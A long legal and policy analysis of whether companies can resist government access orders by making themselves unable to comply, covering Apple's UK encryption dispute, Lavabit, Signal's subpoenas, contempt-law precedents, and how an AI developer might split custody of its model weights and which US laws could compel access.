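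Apple's promise never to build a backdoor did not prevent it from withdrawing the feature altogether. Apple kept its word, but its new British customers still lost the protection.

### Did Apple refuse or comply?

EFF (2025) presents the withdrawal as a refusal. It says Apple had to either build a backdoor or block the feature in Britain, and chose to block it. Martin comes close to the opposite view, writing that Apple appears to have "effectively complied." Because the notice is secret, people can judge whether Apple complied only by comparing what it did with what the press says the government wanted.

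| Users | Can Apple open their backups? | January 2025 notice (reportedly worldwide) | Later notice (reportedly UK only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In Britain, without the feature | Yes | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| In Britain, with the feature already on | No | Not satisfied | Not satisfied |
| Abroad, with the feature on | No | Not satisfied | Does not apply |

For most people in Britain, Apple complied by withdrawing the feature, which achieved what an order to preserve access is meant to achieve. Apple already had the keys to their data, so it did not have to write new code to decrypt it, and investigators with a warrant can now count on finding a readable backup. The withdrawal also preserved access to the data of customers who had never heard of the feature but might have turned it on later.

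Apple has refused, or at least has not yet complied, for users outside the UK. It kept offering them the feature the whole time the UK government was reportedly demanding worldwide access. It was able to do this partly because the American government supported it. Apple gave up one optional feature in one country and continued to sell phones there, whereas Levison had closed Lavabit entirely to avoid running it under an order he objected to.

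When Apple withdrew the feature from Britain, it left a large part of the worldwide notice unmet. That same step met most of the later notice, which was limited to Britain, but Apple still went back to the tribunal. It may want the right to offer the feature in Britain again, or the later notice may contain requirements that nobody has reported.

Apple cannot switch off Advanced Data Protection for British users who turned it on before February 2025, because their keys are on their own devices. Apple has told these users that they will have to turn it off themselves to keep using their iCloud accounts, and that it will give them time to do so. When they do, their devices will upload the keys to Apple's servers.

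As of November 19, 2026, Apple had set no deadline for these users to give up end-to-end encryption, according to a MacRumors report cited in *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice*. They have therefore kept it for 21 months after Apple stopped offering it to others in the UK. The delay may be lawful, because a company does not have to carry out the disputed part of a notice while the minister reviews it, but neither side has said publicly whether Apple asked for a review. Apple may also be waiting for the tribunal's ruling, since users who gave up their keys now could not undo the disclosure if Apple won in 2027.

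## When does a company's inability to comply protect it?

A company that has locked itself out of its customers' data can tell a government that it cannot comply, so nobody can make it comply. The messaging app Signal has given American investigators this answer since 2016. The argument relies on four premises:

1. The company cannot do what the order demands.
2. Courts do not penalize people for failing to do the impossible.
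3. It makes no difference that the company chose to be unable.
4. Nobody can order the company to become able.

Lavabit could not argue in 2013 that it was unable to comply, because it had the encryption keys. American contempt law offers some protection to companies that have no key, but they have to prove that they cannot comply and may have to explain how that came about.

### The missing camera stock

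Luma Camera Service went bankrupt in 1942 with much of its stock missing. A bankruptcy official found that the company's president, Joseph Maggio, had hidden the goods, and ordered him to hand them over. When he did not, a judge ordered him jailed until he complied. The appeals court upheld the jailing order. Its judges were sure that Maggio no longer had the goods and so could not comply, but they wrote that "we must keep a straight face and pretend that he can."

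In *Maggio v. Zeitz* (1948), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected this pretense and sent the case back. The justices reasoned that civil contempt exists to make someone obey, so jailing a person for "omitting an act he is powerless to perform" would only punish him. The judge has to consider whether the person can comply now. The same reasoning should apply to a daily fine like Lavabit's.

The Court noted that a party who cannot comply now may still have committed a crime by putting the property out of reach, or criminal contempt if doing so violated an order. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Defenses—Inability Versus Refusal to Comply*, an archived manual for prosecutors, calls inability a complete defense to criminal contempt too, but only if the inability is in good faith.

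A person who claims inability must also produce evidence of it. In 1979 the Internal Revenue Service demanded the records of two companies from their president, Rylander. He dodged the officials serving the papers for months and did not appear at the hearing where he could have contested the demand. At his contempt hearing he swore that he did not have the records, then refused to answer questions, citing his right not to incriminate himself. In *United States v. Rylander* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled against him, with one justice dissenting, and held that the trial judge could disregard his denial because he had refused to be cross-examined about it.

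Because Rylander had stayed silent at the earlier stage, he also could no longer argue that he had lacked the records when the judge ordered him to produce them. He could show only that he did not have them now, and the judge could presume that he still did.

A company in this position would have to send engineers to testify about where its keys are, who made copies, and who can change the software. It could not refuse to answer by invoking the privilege against self-incrimination, as Rylander did, because corporations don't have that privilege. It should also tell the court at the first opportunity that it cannot comply, as Lavabit's experience with late arguments suggests.

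A company that once had a key will find it harder to show that it cannot comply than one that never did. In Maggio's case, the Court said that past possession is better evidence of present possession for account books than for goods that someone could sell or consume. A key is more like the account books, because using it does not consume it and a copy could be kept anywhere.

### Making yourself unable

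A company is most likely to lose the protection if it destroys something after the government has demanded it. In *Jurney v. MacCracken* (1935), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Senate could cite a witness for contempt if he had let others remove and destroy papers it had subpoenaed, even though nobody could still produce them. If Levison had erased Lavabit's only copies of the keys on August 1, 2013, a daily fine could no longer have made him hand them over, but prosecutors could have charged him with criminal contempt.

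The law is less settled when someone makes compliance impossible before any order arrives. The closest cases involve offshore trusts, in which a foreign trustee controls a person's money. Stephan Jay Lawrence put an estimated $7 million into one in January 1991, two months before he lost a $20.4 million arbitration. Later amendments stated that he could not use his powers over the trust under duress and could never benefit from it. When a bankruptcy judge ordered him to turn over the money, he said he couldn't. The judge jailed him and fined him $10,000 a day.

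The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit upheld the contempt order in *In re Stephan Jay Lawrence* (2002). It agreed with the lower courts that Lawrence still controlled the trust, because he could appoint new trustees, who could make him a beneficiary again. It added that a real inability to comply would not have excused him, because he had created it himself. The court held that this was true even though he had done so before the case began. Lawrence spent about six and a quarter years in prison, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute. He was released in December 2006, after a court found that jail was no longer likely to make him obey.

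The Ninth Circuit was more cautious in *FTC v. Affordable Media, LLC* (1999). The Andersons had put their commissions from a fraudulent investment scheme in a Cook Islands trust, whose terms removed them as trustees if a court ordered them to return the money. They argued that inability is a complete defense even when it is self-inflicted. The judges doubted this but left the question open, because the Andersons had not shown "categorically and in detail" that they could not comply. The court said that people who use trusts designed to frustrate courts face an especially high burden of proof.

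The Eleventh Circuit's view of self-created inability is hard to reconcile with *Maggio*, because jail could not have made Lawrence pay if he was truly unable to. But that part of the ruling was a fallback, and the finding that he still had control is a greater concern for technology companies. Lawrence had no direct access to the money, but he could appoint trustees who did. Apple similarly could not read Farook's iPhone but could sign software that would let the FBI guess the passcode, so a judge could treat its signing key much like Lawrence's power to appoint trustees.

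Lawrence and the Andersons were shielding their own money from people with claims on it, whereas a company that encrypts its service protects its customers from thieves. The Department of Justice had also conceded that Lavabit was free to design its own system. Encryption that a company adopted for every customer years before an investigation should therefore be much safer in court than encryption it added soon after prosecutors contacted it.

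### What Signal could hand over

Signal encrypts messages, calls, contacts, group memberships and profile names end to end, and never collects many other records that services usually keep. Signal's *Government Requests* page lists eight sets of demands published since October 2016, seven from the United States and one from Luxembourg.

In the first half of 2016, a federal grand jury in Virginia subpoenaed Open Whisper Systems, the organization behind Signal, for records on two phone numbers. Investigators wanted names, addresses, payment methods, logs of internet addresses, and any associated accounts they could identify through cookies. One number had no Signal account. For the other, the organization had only the time the user created the account and the date the account last connected to Signal's servers, according to the letters in the ACLU's *Open Whisper Documents* (2016). Its lawyers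 at the ACLU added that a subpoena could not lawfully reach some of the other records, even if the organization had kept them.

Signal has given much the same answer ever since. In 2021 investigators in California asked for "all correspondence" of what appeared to be six users, according to Malwarebytes' *Signal app insists it's so private it can't provide subpoenaed call data*, and Signal again had only those two pieces of information. In March, Signal (2026) published a later subpoena covering 37 phone numbers. Seven had no account, and Signal had nothing from the period in question for 24. It produced what it had for the other six.

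Prosecutors in Washington, DC, tried again on October 5, 2026, giving Signal three days to supply data on four phone numbers. Their standard instructions, apparently written for banks, also asked for images of checks and deposit slips. According to *Machine-checked proofs for Signal's one-to-one chats* (2026), a news summary by the anoni.net community, three of the numbers had no account. For the fourth, Signal supplied the date and time the account was created and the date it last connected. Signal could not supply the time of that last connection because it does not record it.

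None of these published demands appears to have led to a contempt hearing, so Signal has not had to prove that it was unable to comply, as Rylander failed to do. Investigators seem to have accepted its answer. All eight entries on Signal's list concern user data, and none describes an order to change the app. Signal writes its own software, so it could in principle release a version that keeps more data. An order to record one user's future connections would also be harder to resist, because Signal's servers have to handle those connections.

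In November 2026, Google DeepMind published computer-checked proofs that might help Signal in court. They concern the code that protects Signal's one-to-one chats and cover an attacker who controls the network and Signal's servers, which is roughly the position Signal would be in if a court ordered it to read messages. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof in a project that took five people four weeks. An engineer testifying in court could cite such proofs rather than rely only on a company's assurances. But the proofs leave out group chats and the code that generates keys, and they apply to only one version of the software, so they don't cover changes Signal could make in the next version.

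### Lavabit, the iPhone and the UK notice compared

| | Lavabit, 2013 | Apple and the FBI, 2016 | Apple and the UK, 2025 onward |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company held | The TLS keys the FBI wanted | The source code and signing key, but not the passcode | Keys to default backups, but not to most data under Advanced Data Protection |
| What it could still build | A program to record one customer's logins and message headers | Software that allowed unlimited guesses | An update that uploads users' keys |
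| Did the law reach future design? | No | No statute did, and no court ruled on the order to write new software | Yes, but how far is disputed |
| How the company could exit | Close the service | It could not, because the FBI already had the phone | Withdraw the feature or leave the country |
| Who bore the cost | Levison, who lost his business, and customers, who lost their accounts | Apple, which had to fight the order, and the FBI, which had to find another way in | British customers, who can no longer turn the feature on |

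In all three cases the company could still build something useful to investigators. Being unable to read data helps a company resist an order to surrender it, but does little against an order to create access. In 2016 Apple argued that the court had no power to make it write the software the FBI wanted, and did not claim that it couldn't write it.

The court rulings and the three cases suggest that inability is most likely to protect a company that meets these conditions:

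- It never had the means of access, or gave them up before it had reason to expect an order.
- Its design has an ordinary purpose, such as protecting all its customers from theft.
- It can prove its inability with witnesses and documents, and does so at the first hearing.
- It has no practical way to restore access, or no court has the power to make it do so.
- No country where it does business can dictate how it designs its product.

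Almost any company that updates its own software will struggle to show that it has no practical way to restore access. In the United States, it can still argue that a judge may not order it to write new software, because the law on that question is unsettled. In Britain, its defense is weaker because a notice can require new software. An AI developer may find it even harder to show that it has no practical way to restore access, since it has to use its model weights every day.

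### Leaving the market

A company that could build the access, and might be legally required to, can still stop offering the product. When Levison closed Lavabit, the pen/trap order had about 20 days left to run, and the FBI could collect nothing new in that time. The appeals court did not decide whether a judge could have made him keep Lavabit running.

Apple's withdrawal of one feature in Britain cost the company much less, but it also left investigators with much of what they reportedly wanted.

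Signal would have a harder choice because removing encryption would defeat the purpose of its app. A company like this would probably have to leave the country instead. An injunction would then have less force because the company would have no local offices or sales to lose. Much of the harm would fall on its customers, some of whom might move to a service that investigators can read.

In Britain, the company would also have to leave before a review begins, because the ban on harmful changes during a review seems to cover closing down. A threat to leave is probably most useful during the consultation before a notice, when the minister has to consider the effect on the company.

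### What if the government gets in without the company?

But a company may gain little by locking itself out if investigators can get the data some other way. The FBI opened Farook's iPhone with an outside vendor's help about six weeks after Judge Pym ordered Apple to write software to help unlock it. British police used data from hacked EncroChat phones.

This is a serious objection to any claim that the data is safe, but a company can still have good reasons to lock itself out. Hacking one phone leaves most customers protected, and the company can fix the flaw once it learns of it. Apple's engineer warned that a tool the company built itself could be adapted for the next phone in minutes. Another method of access also helps the company in court, because one factor in *New York Telephone* is whether the government needs the company's help.

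One disadvantage, though, is that a company can challenge an order before a judge but may never learn that someone has hacked its product. The reply also works much better for phones than for something valuable that exists as a single file, because one theft gives the thief everything.

### Does success invite legislation?

If companies can defeat warrants by changing their designs, lawmakers may regulate the designs. After the tribunal confirmed the notice to Apple, a British government spokesperson told Martin that decisions affecting public safety belong with elected governments and judges, "not in the boardrooms of technology companies." The complaint is reasonable, because a company that makes its data unreadable has in effect decided how useful a warrant will be. Australia passed a law in 2018 that lets ministers demand new capabilities, and Britain widened its powers in 2024.

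But new laws do not always follow. US officials dropped their plan to extend the wiretap law, and in the decade after the iPhone case Congress does not appear to have settled whether a court can order such software. Signal repeatedly told the public that it had almost nothing to give, and some American investigators responded by asking for less. The subpoena for 37 numbers specifically requested account creation and last connection times, which are almost exactly what Signal keeps. But not every prosecutor has adjusted. The October 2026 subpoena again asked for "all customer or subscriber account information."

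A company can also reply that legislation should settle the matter. Judge Orenstein took this view when he refused to let the All Writs Act substitute for legislation. Legislators have to debate in public and can set limits, as Australia did when it prohibited systemic weaknesses. If a company keeps a spare key hoping to avoid a new law, investigators with a warrant can already get much of what that law would give them.

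That reply is much less reassuring where the law already exists. Parliament gave ministers the power to issue these notices six years before Apple launched Advanced Data Protection. When the feature put British backups out of the government's reach, the Home Secretary could issue a notice without new legislation, and reportedly did about two years later.

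## Can an AI developer lock itself out of the model it runs?

An AI developer could probably build a lock that stops it from copying its own model unless an outside party helps. But it has to use the model all day, so it can't lock itself out as thoroughly as Apple did with Tom's photos. The lock would help most against an order to surrender the weights and hardly at all against an order to run the model.

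### Stored photos and working weights

Apple can store Tom's photos and Signal can deliver messages without reading them, so the keys can stay on users' devices. An AI developer's computers have to do arithmetic with the weights. To produce each piece of an answer, they combine the weights in each layer of the model with numbers that represent the customer's question. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a technical paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, explains that this calculation requires full access to the question, the answer and the weights. Homomorphic encryption could in theory let a computer do the arithmetic on numbers that stay encrypted, but the paper describes it as too immature for the largest models, which have hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights.

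Readable weights therefore exist somewhere in the developer's hardware whenever the model is running. A lock can control which machines hold them and what software those machines run.

End-to-end encryption also gives each user their own keys, so opening one account doesn't open the rest. But a model has one set of weights for everybody, and a single key may protect it. In this respect, the weights are more like Lavabit's TLS keys, which 400,000 customers shared, than like Tom's photos.

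### How to restrict custody

The developer can store the weights encrypted and decrypt them only inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a computer whose memory even the operating system cannot read. It can split the decryption key among several people or organizations so that nobody can use it alone. It can also set up a key service, a program that releases the key only to hardware that proves it is running approved software. To produce this proof, called attestation, the hardware calculates a digital fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs the fingerprint with its own secret key. According to NVIDIA's guide *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the checking system also sends a new random number each time so that nobody can reuse an old proof.

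Companies designed these tools mainly to protect a model from thieves and from the owner of the computers it runs on. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* says they stop an administrator of the host machine from reading the weights in memory, and a thief from reading them off a disk. They do not protect against malicious software supplied by the model's own developer, a compromised administrator of the key service, or a physical attack on the hardware. These exceptions matter more than the protections when the threat is a government order, because the developer and its administrators would receive the order.

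### Has any developer done this?

No frontier developer, meaning a company that builds the most capable models, appears to have publicly described an arrangement that prevents it from accessing its own weights.

In a paper on the subject, Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that the owner of a model with dangerous capabilities may want to isolate the weights from the start of training, so that they are "not directly accessible even to the model owner itself." They suggest this for the top two of the five security levels defined by the research organization RAND, which are meant to withstand attackers such as state-sponsored groups. They describe a general design and do not say that Anthropic has built such a system.

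Anthropic announced in *Activating ASL3 Protections* (2025) that two people must authorize any access to model weights, and its February 2026 risk report describes the second person as another employee. This makes it harder for one dishonest employee to take the weights, but it would do little against an order to the company, because the company can tell both employees to approve.

Anthropic has considered going further. Its *Previous goals* (2026) lists possible security projects from that February, including a study of whether the company could use sealed hardware throughout a model's development and a trial in which even its own researchers would use models only through a software interface, without direct access to the raw weights. In April the company began work on two other projects, and by October, Anthropic (2026) reported, it had built prototypes of working environments with extreme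 security and a system that checks whether an answer came from a particular set of weights. It also planned to run inference in isolated environments. These measures address theft and tampering, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them would stop it from accessing its own model.

Less is public about OpenAI's safeguards. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, they include encrypting model weights in storage and in transit, and requiring approval from several people. If all the approvers work for OpenAI, an order to the company would apply to them too.

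Specialists think the custody of model weights still needs to be strengthened. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 experts and leaders in industry and government what would most improve AI security. Protecting models with sealed hardware ranked fourth in importance, and developing a tamper-proof module for weights ranked eighth. Anthropic says that no frontier developer can yet protect its weights from sophisticated insiders and the most capable governments, according to a summary on the security blog ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

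### Five keyholders, any three of whom must agree

Suppose a developer in San Francisco encrypts its model with one key and splits the key into five shares. It keeps one and gives the others to an auditor in New York, a university in Boston, a foundation in Zurich and a research institute in Oslo. Any three shares can rebuild the key. The US government can easily serve legal orders on three of the holders. If the developer had chosen a university in Toronto instead of Boston, the government could easily serve orders on only two.

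The split works because many parabolas pass through any two points, but only one passes through three points at different horizontal positions. The developer picks a random parabola that crosses the vertical axis at a height equal to the key, and gives each holder one point on it as a share. Three holders together can work out the parabola and read off the key. Two holders learn nothing about the key, because for every possible key there is a parabola that fits both their points. Real systems use a form of whole-number arithmetic in which this is exactly true. The developer can also lose two shares without losing its model.

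The arrangement has four rules:

1. A key service in its own sealed hardware holds the rebuilt key. If the service restarts, three holders must enter their shares again.
2. The service automatically gives the key to any server that proves it is running the one approved image, meaning a complete packaged copy of the software.
3. The developer has to sign any new image, and three holders have to approve it. Changing the key service itself also takes three approvals.
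4. The developer has destroyed every other readable copy of the weights.

Automatic release would be hard to avoid. A busy service starts new servers day and night, and nobody could call three institutions each time.

The table assumes that everyone who receives an order obeys it and nobody breaks the hardware. It does not show whether the law allows each order.

| Order | Who must act | Three holders within reach | Two holders within reach | Closest past case |
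|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrender the weights | Three holders give up their shares | Succeeds | Fails | Lavabit's TLS keys |
| Approve a new image that exports the weights | The developer writes and signs it; three holders approve it | Succeeds | Fails, unless an outside holder approves it without checking | The San Bernardino iPhone |
| Keep or restore a recovery path | Before the lock is in place, the developer alone; afterwards, three holders | Succeeds | Succeeds before the lock is in place, fails afterwards | The UK notice to Apple |
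| Run the model for the government | The developer alone | Succeeds | Succeeds | Levison's offer to collect the data himself |

### Surrendering the weights

The developer can hand over the encrypted file immediately, but nobody can use it without the key. If three holders are in the United States, the government can demand their shares, rebuild the key on its own computer and decrypt the file without anyone having to write software. The rule about approved images doesn't prevent this, because the government never uses the key service. As in the Lavabit case, the holders have something agents can copy that opens far more than one person's data.

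Splitting the key can make the developer's position worse. If the developer had given its own share to a third American institution, the government could collect three shares and get the encrypted file from the cloud company that stores it. The developer might never find out, whereas Levison knew what the FBI wanted. The developer could prevent this by making its own share necessary to decrypt the file.

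If the government can reach only two holders, it has an unreadable file and two shares that cannot decrypt it. It can still keep them in case another holder moves to the United States or an American company buys one. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that someone who steals encrypted weights can keep them until a way to decrypt them appears. The developer could later choose a new key and new holders, but that would not protect a copy the government already had.

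A government might also gain access without the holders' help, as the FBI did when a vendor unlocked Farook's iPhone. If the servers are on its territory, it can seize them while they are running and try to read the weights from memory, an attack that NVIDIA says its design does not prevent.

The chip maker is another weak point. The key service accepts a server's proof because the chip maker vouches for the key that signs it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list theft of such signing keys as a risk, because a thief could forge proofs. A chip maker under government orders could presumably also forge a proof, making the government's software look like the approved image. The key service would then release the model's key automatically, without any keyholder's agreement.

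### Approving software that exports the weights

The approved image already decrypts the weights to use them, but it doesn't send them anywhere. Changing it to also save a readable copy would probably take much less work than the two to four weeks Apple estimated for its unlocking software. The developer would write and sign the new image, and three holders would approve it. The next server to load it would receive the key and write out the weights.

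In San Bernardino, Apple's signature alone would have made the phone accept the software, so Apple could not have told Judge Pym that it was unable to make the software work. In this example, the developer's signature is not enough. If only two holders are within reach, the developer can write and sign the software but cannot make the key service release the key to that software.

This protection depends heavily on whether the holders outside the government's reach check the images they approve. The developer will sometimes need new images to fix bugs. If the foundation in Zurich approves every image it receives, a developer under a secret order could submit the exporting image as a routine update. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend letting every party read the source code, build the program independently, and compare the result with the published version. A holder that did this would notice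 the change, but it would need staff who understand the code.

Updating the image less often would also help, because an unexpected update would stand out. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, a well-designed image can load many different models and might rarely need changing. Someone could also take the weights without any new approval by running a retired image that the key service still accepts and exploiting a security flaw in it.

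The arrangement fails if one administrator can edit the list of approved software. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that whoever can edit the rules for releasing the key can, in practice, decrypt the model. They describe an attacker who takes over the developer's main cloud account and gains access with "a simple policy edit." A court could order the employee who normally uses that account to make the same edit. A developer that split its key among five institutions but left this account in place could not honestly say it was locked out.

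### Keeping or restoring a way back in

An order to preserve access is most effective before the lock is in place. At that stage the developer has readable weights and nobody else has a share of the key, so it doesn't matter where the future keyholders live. The government only has to order the developer to keep a spare key or a readable backup, or not to install the lock at all.

Once the lock is in place, the developer needs three holders to restore its access. They could give it their shares, or approve a change to the key service that lets the developer open the weights alone. If only two holders are within the order's legal reach, the order fails for that model.

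The government could then apply the order to the next model, which the developer will train without any keyholders. It might not have to wait long, because Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists 19 Claude models, the first of which came out in 2023. Similarly, Apple's customers in Britain who had already turned on Advanced Data Protection have so far kept it, but Apple stopped offering it to anyone else there.

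### Running the model for the government

A developer can comply with an order to run the model without the keyholders' help, because the key service is on and the approved image is already running. The government can send questions as any customer does. Levison proposed something similar in 2013, when he offered to collect the target's data himself and keep Lavabit's keys. Where the keyholders are would matter only if the key service restarted and needed their shares.

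The lock may still limit what the government can do with the model. Developers train models to refuse some requests and also run classifiers, which are separate programs that block some requests and answers. Changing the classifiers can change what a customer gets even if the weights stay the same. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights, but Fable 5 has broader blocking.

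If the classifiers run on ordinary servers outside the sealed hardware, the developer can turn them off for the government without telling any keyholder. If the developer instead builds them into the approved image, turning them off would require a new image and three approvals, so an order to run the model without them would also be an order to create a new image. This is probably the lock's best protection against an order to operate the model.

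Removing refusals that the model learned in training requires more training. Anthropic has done this voluntarily for Claude Gov, a version for national security work that refuses fewer requests. Claude Gov runs in two Amazon clouds for classified work, and Anthropic said in February 2026 that it was not monitoring how people used it. A developer that had locked its weights would need the holders to approve a training image before it could make such a version, unless it had kept an earlier readable copy.

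The developer could give the holders more control by making the key service shut down every month unless three of them renewed it. If two of the holders were American, the other three could end the government's use of the model by all refusing to renew, but every paying customer would also lose the service. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest something similar for especially risky models with few users, keeping the key service offline except when a server needs the key. This would work poorly for a popular chatbot.

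### When the developer has readable weights anyway

The example starts after the developer has locked the model, but the developer has to train the model first. The weights change constantly during training, and the developer normally encrypts them for this kind of system only when they are final. Until then, it has readable copies on its own computers. An order that arrives during the weeks or months of training is therefore an ordinary order to surrender something the company has.

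Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest two remedies. The developer can secure its training servers as well as possible and destroy the readable weights once it has made the encrypted copy, or it can do all the training inside sealed hardware, so that no readable copy ever exists outside. The second option would give much better protection, but the paper leaves the design of such a system to others.

Destroying every copy is hard because developers save versions of the model during training, make backups, and give copies to researchers. One forgotten backup could undo the lock and ruin the developer's defense in court, where judges may presume that a company still has what it once had. In the example, the developer would need records showing where every copy went.

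Updates raise the same problem. To improve the locked model, the developer must either train it further in sealed hardware or open it again. Safety research can also require direct access to the weights, because some researchers study what happens inside a model as it works. The more often the developer opens the weights for good reasons, the less convincing it will be when it tells a court that it can't open them.

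### What the lock can still do

This effort is useful even if the government can order the developer to run the model, because using a model through its developer is much less powerful than having a copy. Someone with a copy can train it to stop refusing requests, run it in secret, and keep it after the order expires. While the developer runs the model, its staff know that the government is using it, can usually see how much, and can stop if a court cancels the order.

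The lock also works well against secret copying. If access required the approval of two employees, an official who persuaded both could get the weights without a court order. In the example, the official would have to persuade three separate institutions. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a critical commentary, notes that Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry call for protection against weight theft even by malicious insiders with high levels of access. Splitting the key among outsiders is one of the few measures that directly address this threat.

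Other controls strengthen that protection. NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities* calls for a record of every key release. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. The weights take up several terabytes, and at 10 megabytes per second, for example, copying just two terabytes would take more than two days, giving the security team time to notice.

If informal persuasion fails, the government has to state its demand specifically in an order. In Lavabit's case, Judge Hilton doubted that the pen/trap order covered the encryption keys, but the appeals court ruled against the company without deciding whether it did. An order to approve an image that exports the weights would be much clearer. Each holder would know what the government was asking for and could get its own lawyer, so a challenge would be more likely.

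Finally, the lock delays access, because the government will probably have to ask another country for help if it needs a share from Zurich or Oslo. The FBI had Lavabit's keys 40 days after the first order, even though Levison resisted. The UK's reported demand for worldwide access to Apple's data lasted about seven months before American pressure narrowed it. A similar delay could give a court time to rule or another government time to object, and the developer might have replaced the model with a better one by then.

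The same delay could be harmful if the government had a good reason to hurry, such as a suspicion that a model was dangerous. But officials could still order the developer to test the model, and no keyholder could stop them.

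## Which laws could force a developer to open its model weights?

No current US or British law appears to give officials an express power to demand an AI developer's weights. They would have to rely on laws written for mail, telephones and military production, most of which reach customers' chats more easily than the model itself. The main exception is the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the president direct private industry for national defense, but even that law is better suited to making a developer run its model than hand over a copy.

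### Weights as evidence

A judge can issue a warrant for weights that are evidence of a crime. If an engineer left one AI company and took a model to a rival, prosecutors could ask for a warrant to copy the rival's weights and compare them with the original. This would be an ordinary search for stolen property. A grand jury could also subpoena the same weights.

Prosecutors would find it harder to get the weights if the developer had done nothing wrong. If a customer used a model to break into a hospital's computers, most of the useful evidence would be in that customer's chats. Investigators might also want to know how the model responds to the same requests, but the developer could run that test for them. A demand for the weights would then look like the demand for Lavabit's encryption keys, which could have given investigators access to far more than they needed.

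Even a valid warrant would only let investigators examine the weights for evidence, not let an intelligence agency use the model for its own work.

If the developer had encrypted the weights and split the key among several people, agents could seize the encrypted file and demand each person's share of the key. The court that heard Lavabit's appeal did not decide whether the government can use a warrant to obtain a key that belongs to an innocent company.

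### Surveillance law fits the chats

Investigators could use a pen/trap order to learn when a suspect logged in to a chatbot and from which internet address. They could use a warrant under the Stored Communications Act to obtain the text of the suspect's chats. Neither applies to the weights, because they are not a communication and contain no record of who contacted whom.

Prosecutors stretched the Stored Communications Act when they applied it to Lavabit's TLS keys, and they would have to stretch it further to reach model weights, because the same weights serve every customer and contain nothing about a particular customer's account.

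An order for chats could still lead a developer to weaken the protection on its weights. Suppose the developer designs its service so that customers' questions, like the weights, are readable only inside sealed hardware. To record one suspect's chats, it would need a new software image, which outside keyholders would have to approve. The developer might prefer to keep sole power to change the image so that it can obey such orders quickly. But it could use the same power to export the weights, and a court could order it to do so.

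### The All Writs Act and the exporting image

Prosecutors would need a valid warrant for the weights before they could ask for help under the All Writs Act. Suppose they have one in the San Bernardino-style version of the five-keyholder example. They want the San Francisco developer to write a software image that exports the weights, and they want the New York auditor and the Boston university to approve it. A judge would probably apply the three factors from *New York Telephone* to each organization separately.

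The developer is more closely connected to the case than Apple was, because it owns the weights and runs them every day, whereas Farook's phone belonged to the county. The auditor and the university are much more remote from any crime, but prosecutors could reply that both agreed to control access to the model, so their refusal would block the warrant.

The work would be a light burden, since the developer already writes new software images and an approval might take minutes. The possible consequences are more serious, because an exported model runs on any suitable hardware and whoever has the copy can keep it indefinitely, whereas Apple would have tied its software to one phone. In 2016, prosecutors treated later harm as speculation. A judge might find that argument harder to accept when the developer's business depends on keeping one file secret.

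The government would also have to explain why it can't learn what it needs by asking the model questions. It has a good answer in the theft case, because comparing two sets of weights requires both sets, but probably not in most other cases.

If the government's real purpose were military, the developer could also argue that Congress has already passed a law on directing industry for national defense, and that a court should not use the All Writs Act to get around that law's limits. This argument would be much less useful in a criminal investigation.

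An order against a developer suspected of a crime therefore has a fair chance of succeeding. A developer that isn't suspected of one could rely on Judge Orenstein's reasoning, although other judges are free to reject it.

### What the Defense Production Act allows

Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) during the Korean War. *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes the three parts of that law still in force. Title I lets the president require companies to accept government contracts and give them priority over other orders. Title III offers companies financial incentives, such as loans and purchase commitments, to expand production. Title VII contains definitions and general powers. Only Title I could make an unwilling developer do business with the government.

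Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic in February 2026, when the company refused to drop its limits on military use of Claude. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, argues that whether the Act could compel the company depends on what the government demands, because the powers in Title I differ greatly in reach.

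A priority order puts the government ahead of other customers for something the company already sells. A developer would have to answer the Pentagon's requests first. Officials use this power regularly, including for software and IT services, and Rozenshtein regards it as well established.

The president can go further and require anyone he finds capable of the work to accept and perform a contract, so a developer may have to take the government as a customer even if it doesn't want to.

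The allocation power is the broadest. It lets the president decide who gets goods, services and the use of facilities, on whatever conditions he thinks national defense requires. The government rationed aluminum and copper this way during the Korean War. During the coronavirus pandemic, the first Trump and Biden administrations used Title I's broader powers to redirect vaccines, test kits and medical supplies. An allocation order might reserve part of a developer's data centers for military work. But according to James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites, presidents have barely used the allocation power since the 1950s, so courts have said little about its limits.

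Only when the president uses the Act to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market must the president find that the material is scarce and critical, and that the government can't meet its defense needs without seriously disrupting that market. An order telling one developer to serve one agency probably would not need this finding.

A developer would also struggle to argue that the Defense Production Act does not cover AI. President Biden used Title VII of the Act, in an executive order that has since been rescinded, to make AI companies report on their training, safety tests and model weights. A new order of this kind could force a developer to reveal who holds the shares of its key, but it would not force anyone to use them.

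### The limit on items a company does not supply

The statute doesn't clearly say whether the government can demand a product that a company has never sold. The Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security have taken the view that it can. Baker disagrees and says Congress should have stated such a power clearly if it meant to grant one. Rozenshtein adds that the Supreme Court has recently been skeptical when officials claim vast powers from unclear wording, as when it struck down most of the Trump administration's emergency tariffs.

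Under the Commerce Department's regulations, a company may reject a priority order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed." Weights seem to fit this description. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) explains that the leading American developers have traditionally kept their weights private and sold access to models running on their own servers. Another exception in the regulations fits even better, because it usually lets a company refuse to sell something it makes only for its own use if it has filled no orders for it in the past two years.

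A developer would weaken both defenses by licensing its weights to even one outside buyer. Publishing the weights of the model in question would also weaken them, although the government would then not need an order.

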